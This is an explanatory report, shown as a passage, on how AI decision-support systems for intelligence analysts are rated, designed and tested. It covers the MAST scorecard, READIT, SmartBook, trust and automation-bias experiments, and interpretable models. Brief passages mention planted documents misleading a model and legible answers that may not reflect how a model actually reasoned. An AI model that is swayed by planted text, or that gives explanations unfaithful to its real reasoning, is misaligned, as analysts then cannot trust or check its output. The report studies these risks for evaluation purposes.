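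> 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent

A true claim with an 80 per cent chance of appearing in each run would pass the filter about 90 per cent of the time. But if a planted document misleads the model every time, the runs are not independent, and the false claim would pass too. Agreement between runs shows only that the model reads the reports consistently, and the reports themselves may be wrong.

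The analyst therefore needs to know whether a confidence figure measures how accurately the summary reflects its sources or how likely the claim is to be true. A system could assign 95 per cent confidence to the statement that report 12 describes the buyer as a front company, yet have no basis for judging whether the report is right. In 2019, Blasch and colleagues suggested a standard statement that gives an event's probability and its sources, followed by a percentage for confidence in the judgement. A percentage alone would not satisfy ICD 203, which calls for analysts to explain the basis for their confidence.

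### From scorecard to design method

A developer can use MAST to find out that a finished system is weak on alternatives, but by then the weakness may be expensive to fix. In *PADTHAI-MM*, Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned the scorecard into a series of design steps. Most of the team work at Arizona State University, and two helped create MAST. They tried the method by building READIT, a research system that helps intelligence analysts search and summarise large collections of text.

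In step 0, the team talks to the people who do the work to find where AI could usefully support it. After consulting intelligence experts, the READIT team chose the task of monitoring social media for security threats.

Step 1 sets out what the system must do, including how many errors users can tolerate and what would happen if it failed. READIT had to find posts that matched an analyst's keywords, measure their influence and summarise the most important ones by copying sentences from them.

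In step 2, the team sets a target MAST rating for each standard. For the experiment, the researchers planned two versions of READIT, a fuller one with a target of 3 on every standard and a bare one with a target of 1.

The targets guide the choice of features in step 3. To reach a 3 for uncertainty, for example, the researchers wanted a system that gave an accuracy score, explained how it calculated the score, and identified what kind of extra data would make the result more certain. To reach a 3 for sourcing, they wanted it to ignore duplicate reports and list the number and quality of the sources behind each result.

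Step 4 combines the features into mock-ups, and in step 5 people outside the team rate them. The researchers showed each of 43 online participants a recorded tour of one of two versions. The tour followed an imaginary analyst monitoring public reaction to a new US consulate in London. The fuller version received higher ratings on every standard except relevance to the customer.

In step 6, the team decides whether to build the design, revise it or start again. The mock-up of the first design had met its rating targets, but the ratings had not revealed that the system couldn't be built with the available data. Pilot participants and the project's stakeholders doubted that the design could become a credible working system, partly because the researchers had no suitable social media data. The researchers redesigned it for a public collection of thousands of invented news reports containing clues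 to a terrorist plot.

In step 7, the team built working prototypes of both new versions with PEGASUS, a language model that writes summaries in its own words. In step 8, 23 DHS intelligence analysts took part in testing the prototypes on realistic tasks. In step 9, the team decides whether the system is ready to use. The researchers stopped there because they had built READIT for research.

### What the fuller version of READIT adds

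Both versions group related documents into topics, summarise them, show which topics resemble each other and place them on a timeline. Only the fuller version has:

- the full text of the documents behind each summary;
- a page describing the documents and their sources, with information about similar searches by other agencies;
- an "About" page covering the models, training data, possible biases, test results and recommended uses;
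- a map of the topics, with the most important terms in each;
- numerical scores for how similar two topics are, and an explanation of how the system calculates them;
- an option to reorder the similarity chart so that related topics appear together;
- filters for topic and location;
- charts and a timeline that respond when the analyst clicks on them.

The first feature on this list matters most, because an analyst using the bare version can't open a document to check PEGASUS's summary of it.

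Some of the other features fit their standards poorly. READIT presents its similarity scores as a measure of uncertainty. It calculates them by representing each topic as a list of numbers and measuring the angle between the two lists. In a simplified version that counts only the words "port" and "explosive", one topic might contain them three and four times, and another four and three times. Their similarity is:

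> (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, each of which is the square root of 3² + 4². A score of 0.96 shows that the topics use very similar words. The score would be the same if one topic consisted of true reports and the other of false ones. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain how uncertain their main judgements are, which word similarity does not measure.

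The design fits the standard on considering alternatives just as poorly. Cohen and colleagues count the reordering of the similarity chart as an alternative view. The reordering may help an analyst notice a connection, but it doesn't offer a second explanation of the evidence. The abandoned first design came closer to meeting the standard because it had an alert that suggested generating another summary when the data were especially uncertain.

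### SmartBook

*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses news articles to draft situation reports, which summarise the state of an unfolding event. The researchers started with analysts instead of a directive, and they tested the system mainly on the war in Ukraine. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funded the work.

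They first interviewed ten analysts with military backgrounds. Eight applied much the same standards of trust to AI as to people, wanting dependable information, visible reasoning and facts they could verify. British officials in the CETaS exercise, however, examined AI-derived material more closely than other intelligence. Of the ten analysts, four wanted to influence everything from the choice of sources to the report's narrative, while six were content to review the result as they would a junior colleague's draft.

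In the design sessions that followed, the same analysts worked through a storyboard of how a situation report is produced. They acted out each stage with sample events, using search engines and ChatGPT. They asked for sources they could trace, control over the level of detail, and an interface that followed their usual order of work.

SmartBook divides events into two-week periods and groups the news from each period into chapters. GPT-4 writes questions about each chapter, such as why a military attacked a particular city. A smaller model finds sentences in the articles that seem to answer a question, and another scores how well each passage answers it. GPT-4 then writes a summary from the five best passages and cites them. An analyst can trace a sentence in the summary to the claim behind it, then to the surrounding passage and details of the source, including a rating of the outlet's political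 bias.

When Gangi Reddy and colleagues tested the system with ten analysts, all ten found and used its main features, and eight considered its information accurate and reliable. The analysts checked sources thoroughly at first and less as they grew used to the system. The researchers present this as growing trust, but it would be a problem if the analysts began checking less before they had good evidence that the system was accurate.

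Six students and graduates with language-technology experience rated the usefulness of summaries on a five-point scale. SmartBook's summaries scored 4.17, compared with 3.77 and 3.83 for two simpler methods, a model that summarised whole articles and one that searched the web. This supports SmartBook's approach of picking out relevant claims before writing, although the evaluators were not intelligence analysts.

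SmartBook cited a source for 97 per cent of its sentences, but a model trained to compare sentences with their cited passages rated only 69.2 per cent of sentences as fully supported. One summary reproduced in the paper appears to name a 15-year-old girl killed in Dnipro as Kyrylo Tymoshenko, who was a senior official in Ukraine's presidential office.

An experienced analyst edited 94 SmartBook summaries to a professional standard. Fifteen per cent needed no changes. The analyst mostly added material to the rest, with insertions of 49.6 per cent and deletions of only 2.3 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that SmartBook produces a good first draft. The low deletion rate is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the same analyst found inaccurate information in 18.6 per cent of summaries and important omissions in more than half.

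SmartBook did not check whether its news sources were credible or give a confidence level for each claim, so it would score poorly on two of MAST's standards despite its links. The researchers proposed adding a "verification score" based on the source, supporting evidence and the record of similar claims.

### Newer systems for drafting reports

SmartBook (2023) used models that are now old. Some of the closest recent work concerns cyber threats, where researchers can use public reports about hacking groups. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests whether language models can turn an article into a threat report. The models must extract technical signs of an attack (such as the addresses attackers used), match the attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue, and write a summary that experts judge by their own criteria. Splitting the task lets researchers see whether a poor report resulted from a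 missed fact or from bad writing.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises researchers for treating a drafted report as if it were verified intelligence. It cites an evaluation that tested models on sorting, searching and drafting. The models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions about who was behind an attack. The survey recommends producing reports in stages, with explicit steps for revision. SmartBook already selected evidence before writing, but it had no later stage for checking the finished sentences against their sources.

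### British guidance on working with analysts

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) is guidance from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It offers eight principles for people who design, buy or assess AI:

1. Let analysts help decide how to measure the system.
2. Ask what knowledge the system should produce and what could distort it.
3. Map how the new system connects to older ones.
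4. Study how analysts do the task, including the cues they use and the points where they make decisions.
5. Settle the ethics of any research on users early.
6. Measure how demanding the work feels before and after AI arrives.
7. Make the system's workings visible, because analysts trust opaque systems less and take longer to use them.
8. Test it in realistic conditions as well as in the laboratory.

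The second principle requires more than MAST's sourcing standard usually does. In Dstl's example, a police officer who handles an incident with a verbal warning may not record it, so an area with little recorded crime may simply have officers who prefer warnings. A system could link every figure to a genuine police record and still mislead the analyst. Its designers would need to explain how the data was created as well as where they got it.

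Dstl also distinguishes between structured methods, which analysts can write down as steps, and the intuition that comes from experience. An experienced analyst may recognise a pattern before she can explain it. AI supports structured methods more easily, so a team that designs only for written standards may neglect intuition. ICD 203 would still require her to justify her conclusion in writing, but a good system could help her explore the hunch first.

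### The limits of scoring

MAST applies standards for written assessments to systems that may not write anything. A ship detector makes no argument whose logic could be rated, and a translation tool shouldn't add its own alternatives to what a speaker meant. Under the scorecard, both could receive a 0 for not doing something nobody wants them to do. It would be clearer to mark such standards "not applicable" and record the reason before the rating begins. Otherwise a team may add a feature just to improve the score, which would crowd the screen without helping the analyst.

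The ratings are also judgements, so raters may disagree. The summariser in the worked example scored 0 for distinguishing evidence from judgement because its sentence mixed the two. Another rater might give it a 2 if it came with links and good documentation, since Blasch and colleagues use those features to illustrate a "good" system. They also gave WATCHMAN a 3 for alternatives because it provides its top 20 assessments, but a long list does not show that the system evaluated any of them properly.

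The READIT ratings have another weakness, because Cohen and colleagues gave participants a description of the relevant features next to each question. Participants rating the bare version, for example, read that it could not show alternative results, so their low ratings for alternatives are weak evidence of what they would have noticed by using the system themselves.

Software might apply the criteria more uniformly than people do. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) presents MESSALA, which rates cybersecurity reports on five-point scales, and compares its ratings with those of veteran practitioners. However, a language model wrote some of the reports in the comparison, and another automated step discarded the weakest of these. Agreement on the remaining generated reports would be limited evidence that the software could judge real ones.

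A system can earn a high total score despite a serious fault. A system that scored 3 on eight standards and 0 on sourcing would total 24 out of 27, only one point less than WATCHMAN, while a system that scored 2 on every standard would total 18. An analyst writing a finished assessment could probably use the second system but not the first, because the first would give her no way to describe where its claims came from. Agencies can avoid this problem by treating the targets in step 2 of PADTHAI-MM as minimums, so that a high score on one standard cannot make up for failure on another.

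Even a system that met every minimum might not improve analysis. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) caution in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that higher MAST ratings may not mean that people and AI perform better together. The ratings also leave out much of what makes a system reliable. MAST's consistency standard covers whether a system explains changes from its earlier judgements, but not whether it gives the same answer when a question is reworded. None of the nine standards covers resistance to planted instructions.

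## Do more understandable systems lead to better analysis?

People who receive more information about an AI system usually think better of it, but experiments so far give little evidence that they make better decisions. Salehi and colleagues drew on two such experiments, one with airport security officers and one with intelligence analysts, when they cautioned that higher MAST ratings may not improve performance.

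### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Cohen and colleagues describe trust as the attitude that another agent can help someone reach their goals in a risky situation. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely whether it deserves that trust. Appropriate reliance is a behaviour in which the analyst accepts the system's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

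Relying on a system improves decisions only when the reliance is appropriate. Suppose the shipping software answers 100 yes-or-no questions about containers and gets 80 right. The analyst accepts or reverses each answer, and the developers then add explanations to the screen. The table uses invented figures to show two possible results.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
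|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanations | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| After, if she only trusts it more | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| After, if she can tell good answers from bad | 76 | 16 | 92 |

In the middle row, the analyst accepts more of the software's answers, both right and wrong. She would probably rate the software as more trustworthy, but she makes no more correct decisions than before, and she now accepts 16 wrong answers instead of eight. If those errors are serious, such as clearing a container of missile parts, the explanations have made her work worse.

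Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Increased trust in a system could mean less algorithm aversion or more automation bias, and a study that measures only trust can't distinguish between them.

### The face-matching experiment

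Salehi and colleagues ran their larger experiment with 146 security officers at three US airports. Each officer compared 80 pairs of photographs, one from an identity document and one supposedly taken at the airport, and decided whether they showed the same person. Half the pairs were easy, and the hard ones came largely from a collection of photographs of siblings. After answering each pair, the officer saw the result from a face-recognition system called Facewise and could then change their answer.

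Half the officers used a version of Facewise that gave only the result "same" or "different". The others used a version designed to score well on MAST. It also had a confidence score, an alert when a result was very uncertain, a check for expired or altered documents, and a page about the system and the people in its training photographs.

| | Fuller version | Barer version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
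| MAST rating (from 9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | below 0.001 |
| Trust, general questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 |
| Trust, questionnaire on purpose, process and performance | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 75% | 0.097 |
| Seconds per decision | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.010 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect. Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the fuller version raised trust on one of the two questionnaires and slowed the officers down, but did not clearly make them more accurate.

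The fuller version may still have helped a little. The officers' scores varied enough that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about half a percentage point to a gain of about four and a half. If the true gain was two points, the fuller version produced an average of 1.6 extra correct answers per 80 pairs and added 160 seconds, or about 100 seconds for each extra correct answer. An agency might accept the extra time when looking for impostors but not when sorting routine reports.

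Comparing the officers with the algorithm is less encouraging. On its own, Facewise was right in about 60 per cent of the hard cases and more than 95 per cent of the easy ones. With 40 pairs of each kind, that comes to:

> (40 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.95) ÷ 80 = 0.775, or about 78 per cent

Officers with the fuller version therefore did about as well as the algorithm would have done alone, and officers with the barer version did slightly worse. Facewise got about 18 of the 80 pairs wrong, so the officers had plenty to correct, but on average those with the fuller version must have introduced about as many errors as they removed. Because no group worked without AI, the experiment also can't show how much Facewise helped the officers.

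*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed greater gains. Combinations tended to do better than either partner when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An agency therefore can't assume that adding an analyst to a system corrects the system's mistakes. The results are more hopeful for drafting than for sorting, although a draft that reads better may not be more accurate.

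Salehi and colleagues did not check whether officers trusted Facewise more when it was more likely to be right, though they note that their data might allow it. Officers who relied on the system appropriately would have followed it on most easy pairs and questioned it more often on hard ones. According to Cohen and colleagues, a later analysis of face matching found that how people interacted with the system helped explain when features like these improved decisions. The small average difference may therefore combine larger gains in some situations with losses in others.

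### The intelligence reporting experiment

The smaller experiment is closer to intelligence work. Twenty-three analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used READIT, the research system that groups and summarises documents, to investigate a terrorist threat in a fictional city. They had about an hour to search a collection of news reports, which included several plausible false leads, and write a 250-word report on what was behind the threat. Four researchers scored each analyst's report against the known answer.

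Eleven analysts used the fuller version and 12 used the barer one. Those with the fuller version gave it higher MAST ratings (27.8 against 19.9) and found it more credible and less risky. They also scored it higher on the general trust questionnaire (5.11 against 4.42), but with so few analysts, that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.119).

The analysts' reports were no better with the fuller version, scoring 2.82 on average compared with 3.33 with the barer one. The p-value was 0.505, which means a gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if the versions were equally useful, so the result is no reason to think that the fuller version harmed the analysts' work.

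The experiment also does not show that the versions were equally useful. It found no large effect on report quality, but it could easily have missed a smaller, useful one. Scores varied widely within each group, and the data are compatible with anything from the fuller version lowering the average by about two points to raising it by one. With 23 people, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.2 points, which is two-thirds of the average score in the group using the barer version. Detecting a half-point difference would have taken roughly 200 analysts in each group.

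Large samples of analysts are hard to get. Salehi and colleagues could not pay federal employees to take part, and they recruited fewer intelligence analysts than they had intended. Future experiments could collect more data from each volunteer by giving her many short tasks, some with explanations and some without, and comparing her results on the two kinds of task.

The design may also have hidden some of the benefit. One chart in the fuller version used larger bubbles for more normal topics, and the researchers suspect that some analysts took size as a sign of importance. Because the analysts were looking for unusual events, that mistake would have led them to the wrong topics. The researchers had also improved the software's output by hand to make READIT more useful, so the analysts probably saw fewer errors than an unedited summariser would have made. They therefore probably had less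 need to open the original documents, which only the fuller version allowed.

### Letting analysts choose the level of explanation

The National Intelligence University study *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) favoured giving people a choice of explanation. Hood, a researcher from the imagery agency NGA, ran two experiments on explanations, but only one tested choice.

In the experiment without a choice, analysts with a background in satellite imagery counted four-door cars in four blurry images. An AI system supposedly gave each analyst its own count. One group saw a single number, while the other saw a table of statistics and estimates from six models, with instructions for finding the model that best fit the data. Of the 75 analysts who started, 47 finished.

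The group with the detailed table was more accurate, with counts off by an average of 3.9 cars compared with 6.1 (p = 0.025). But their answers were not significantly closer to the AI's advice, so they had apparently improved without relying on it more.

How Hood built the system may explain this. It had no working AI. The advice consisted of random numbers that averaged out to the correct count, and the statistics in the table were also made up, so analysts couldn't have used them to learn when a particular piece of advice was good. Hood suggests that the participants worked harder on the task. The table may also have made them more cautious by showing how much the models disagreed. In the sample he prints, the simple version shows only an estimate of 4 cars, while the table shows six estimates ranging from 4 to 26, which gives an analyst good reason to count the cars herself.

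For the experiment on choice, Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors from NGA to count mistakes in passages of text. He told everyone about both formats. He let half of them choose a format and randomly assigned one to the rest. About two-thirds of those with a choice picked the simple format.

| | Average error in count, simple format | Average error in count, detailed format |
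|---|---|---|
| Format assigned | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Format chosen | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Letting participants choose a format appeared to remove the disadvantage of the simple one. Those who chose the simple format did about as well as those who chose the detailed one. Choice also seemed to keep people interested, as 55 of the 62 participants who could choose finished the task, compared with 28 of the 62 who could not.

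That difference in completion is itself a striking result, but it weakens the comparison of errors. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but more than half of one group then left, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or skilled. People who chose their own format may also have picked the one that suited them. Only 14 people finished in each group that was assigned a format.

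Hood is also inconsistent about whether analysts liked the detailed version. His results for the car-counting task show that it reduced dislike of the AI, but he writes in his conclusion that it increased dislike. His participants were poor judges of their own reliance. In both experiments, those with the simple format reported relying on the AI more, but their answers did not show greater reliance. Agencies that want to know whether analysts rely too heavily on a system should therefore look at the analysts' decisions instead of asking them.

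Another pair of experiments in the monograph suggests that reliance on AI can change for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Members of the public decided whether to produce imaginary films, with advice from an AI. Hood led some of them to believe they were experts. When the advice switched between words and percentages after the practice round, the supposed non-experts accepted more of it, while the supposed experts changed little. The task was far from intelligence work and had no correct answers, but the result is a reason to test even cosmetic changes to an interface. Hood recommends that managers judge AI by the results people and systems achieve together, not only by the system's own error rates.

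### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments on national security tasks have examined how readily people follow AI advice, but have not tested the effect of explaining that advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

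People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If the same pattern holds for analysts, a brief introduction to a new tool could make them overconfident. However, the study compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned.

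*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test, given to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for members of the public.

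The two groups' average trust in AI was almost the same, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. The cadets were less likely to follow bad advice even though they trusted AI slightly more, which is good evidence that a trust questionnaire can't replace a measure of reliance.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but people who are only guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers to the AI's.

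Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias. The figure is doubtful, because in many of these trials the cadets may have already given the right answer and stuck with it. The researchers say they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520 trials with advice. The published results cover 516, so hardly any can have been excluded.

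The cadets paid more attention to a system's testing record than to whether the advice came from a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. That was sensible given what they knew, but the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. An approval label on an intelligence system could likewise make analysts accept more of its output, including its mistakes, so an agency needs to be sure that the testing covered the task the system will be used for.

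Intelligence analysts may be more vulnerable to automation bias than these results suggest. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas a system in regular use would normally be right much more often. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiment also covered only mistakes from following bad advice, not failures to act when a system gives no alert.

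### Analysts using language models

None of these experiments used a current language model. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* surveyed AI for open-source investigations and found no paper that measured whether decisions made with AI-assisted intelligence were faster, more accurate or better calibrated. Researchers had usually evaluated only the software's output.

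Some evidence comes from finance. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied reports that financial analysts wrote before and after adopting an AI platform from the data company FactSet. From early 2024, their reports drew on more text, tables and figures and covered more topics. An intelligence manager might welcome the same change, but using more sources does not necessarily make a conclusion more accurate.

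The older results are also harder to apply to language models. An officer using Facewise could examine both photographs in a few seconds, but checking every claim in a long summary takes far longer. Explanations that point an analyst to the right passage could therefore help more than explanations did in face matching, but a convincing explanation of a false claim could also do more harm.

### Why the fuller versions did not clearly help

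The evidence does not establish that explanations do little for decisions. Cohen and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people see a system as more trustworthy without substantially improving their performance. The Facewise results are similar, though there may have been a small gain. READIT had too few participants to determine whether explanations helped, and Hood's analysts did better with the detailed format. Hood's result complicates both sides of the argument, because people improved after seeing an "explanation" that contained no information about whether the advice was right.

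More likely, these systems offered the wrong kind of information. Few of the additions to Facewise helped an officer decide whether two particular faces matched. A document's expiry date, for example, has no bearing on that question. The page of alternatives gave probabilities that the faces were similar or dissimilar, but Facewise calculated both from its confidence score, so they added almost nothing to it. The system did not point out any difference in the ears or jaw that the officer could check for herself. The confidence score was the most promising feature, but it could have helped only if it was lower for the pairs that Facewise got wrong, and the published comparison doesn't show whether it was.

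Hood's results suggest that a display helps when it prompts the user to do her own checking. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite similarly found that the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage people to examine the output critically and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For an intelligence summary, this favours showing the source passage beside each claim over a general account of how the model works. Having the analyst write down her own view before she sees the system's might also help, though the Facewise officers did this and still did no better than the algorithm.

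The experiments also left out audit and error correction, where understandable systems may have their greatest value. Each participant worked alone, in one sitting, and nobody reviewed the result. In an agency, a colleague checks the draft, and new reporting may discredit a source months later. If the system recorded which reports supported each claim, the agency could find and correct every assessment that relied on that source. READIT's fuller version could have made mistakes in its first reports easier to find, even if those reports scored poorly.

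This benefit is plausible, but the experiments didn't test for it, so supporters of explainable AI shouldn't treat it as proven. It could also fail to appear if reviewers are too busy to consult the records.

An agency could test all three readings in one experiment. It would plant known errors in a language model's output, such as a mistranslated name, a citation that does not support its claim and an important report left out of a summary. Some analysts would work without AI, some would see only the model's answer, some would see the answer with a confidence score, and some would see the answer with the source passages. Researchers would count the errors each group accepted and the correct claims it rejected, and compare every group with the model alone. They would then give the drafts to reviewers and record how many of the remaining errors the reviewers found and how long they took. A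 month later, the researchers would tell the analysts that one source had been lying and count how many of the affected judgements each group could identify.

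## Does understanding cost accuracy, and can testing take its place?

An explanation that helps analysts catch mistakes may not be worth having if providing it makes the system less accurate. Software that scores tidy records, such as shipping data, often loses little or no accuracy, although many developers have assumed that a loss is unavoidable. For language models, one experiment measured a large loss, and later work may have found a way to avoid it. Some people argue that agencies should ask for proof of good performance instead of explanations. That can work for translation, where testers can collect thousands of verified answers, but not for warnings of rare events.

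### How practitioners described the trade-off in 2020

Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, said in Defense One's *Spies Like AI* (2020) that most neural networks "with a high rate of accuracy are not easily interpretable". These networks pass data through many layers of simple calculations, using numbers set by training. According to the article, companies can often accept poor interpretability because they care mainly about the output, but national security leaders have to defend their decisions to lawmakers.

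Jana Eggers, chief executive of the AI company Nara Logics, had replaced neural networks with genetic algorithms in some of her national security work because she considered genetic algorithms easier to trace. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best and alters them to produce the next generation. A developer can follow each generation, but whether an analyst can understand the result depends on what the algorithm is evolving. An analyst could read a short list of rules, but the weights of a neural network would be as opaque as before.

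Eggers also noted that making neural networks transparent takes a lot of computing power. If an explanation method reruns a model 1,000 times for each message, explaining 100,000 messages takes 100 million runs. An agency could avoid most of those runs by explaining only the messages the software flags, but then nobody would see why the software didn't flag the others.

### What DARPA's programme found

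Matheny and Eggers gave no figures for the loss of accuracy. DARPA started a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and illustrated it with what is now the best-known graph of the subject. The graph ranked deep learning, which uses large neural networks, highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and ranked decision trees the opposite way. They called it "notional", meaning that it plotted no measurements.

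The programme's intended users included intelligence analysts who receive recommendations from a data-analysis system, many of them false alarms, and have to decide which to pursue. Eleven teams tried to help such users. Some modified neural networks to learn features people could recognise, some built interpretable models, and others inferred a simpler model from an opaque one's behaviour.

At least one explanation technique made a system more accurate. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Matt Turek, the DARPA official who later ran the programme, gives results for Guided Zoom, from the University of California, Berkeley. Guided Zoom compares the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and can then correct the decision. The technique raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 per cent on dogs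 and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft, where it eliminated about one error in nine.

These results show that developers can use information gathered for an explanation to improve a system. The classifier was still an opaque neural network, however, so the results are not evidence that an interpretable model would have done as well.

The programme's user studies, with about 12,700 participants, found that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. In one study, radiologists were better at predicting an algorithm's conclusion than at diagnosing the patient's condition, so a person can learn how a system behaves without learning whether it is right.

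### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, attacked DARPA's graph because it came from no experiment and its axes had no units. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, which are tables with columns that mean something to a person, such as a buyer's age or a declared price. She argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once developers have prepared such data well.

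The reason is that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. For example, if customs officers have searched 2,000 containers and the best model misjudges 20 per cent of them, chance makes that error rate uncertain by nearly two percentage points either way, so the data can't reliably separate this model from others with slightly different error rates. There may be thousands of these, because different details often carry much of the same information. A newly founded buyer will often have no website and no earlier shipments, so a model could rely on any of the three. Rudin argues that a set of good models this large often contains at least one that a person can read.

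Developers can search for it by telling the software to minimise:

> share of past cases misjudged + λ × number of rules

λ (lambda) is the amount of accuracy users would give up to remove one rule. If λ is 0.01, a model with ten rules and a 20 per cent error rate scores 0.30, while a model with three rules and a 22 per cent error rate scores 0.25. The software chooses the model with the lower score, which here is the one with three rules. A lower λ gives accuracy more weight.

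Rudin's main published comparison concerns criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. A program called CORELS produced this complete alternative:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
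3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two made both kinds of error at similar rates. The short list is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three.

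This comparison is limited evidence about neural networks. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its formula were public. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy and extra factors did not make COMPAS more accurate. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

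She also draws on her work on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The researchers made larger gains by seeing what a model had relied on, finding faults in the data and trying again. The most accurate models they found were simple ones built this way. In the shipping case, an analyst who saw that the software penalised new firms might remember that customs officers used to search those firms more often, and ask the developers to correct for it.

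Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing to build. She proposes two rules. The stricter would ban an opaque model from high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. The milder would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. An agency could put the milder rule in its contracts now, and would learn how much accuracy, if any, it gained by using an opaque model.

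Her reply to the objection that people will game a published model fits intelligence work badly. She says gaming is usually a sign of poor design, since raising a credit score should require becoming a better borrower. But a smuggler who learned that the software penalised new firms could buy an old one and carry on smuggling. An agency can deal with this by letting its analysts read the model and keeping it from outsiders.

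### Why images, speech and language are different

A color photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, and no single number can identify a ship, because the same pixel can show a ship's bow in one image and water in the next. A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, so the model has to learn its own features, which may not match anything people have a word for. Sound recordings pose the same problem. The words in a text are readable, but their meaning depends on context, and a summariser has to handle sentences that nobody has written before.

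Rudin concedes that neural networks have brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She argues that developers can still make vision models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. For example, they can design a model to match new images to known examples, so that an analyst could see which known ships it matched to a new one. No comparable model summarizes or translates text nearly as well as the large opaque ones.

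Agencies can combine the two approaches. An opaque model could translate the manifest for the industrial pumps, and a readable points system could then score the shipment. The analyst could follow the scoring, but she would still need to check the translation, because the points system would treat a mistranslated name as correct.

### Training language models to give checkable answers

Nobody can read a large language model like a list of rules, so some researchers train it to write answers that people can check. The main study is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI. They call an answer legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. A legible argument may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

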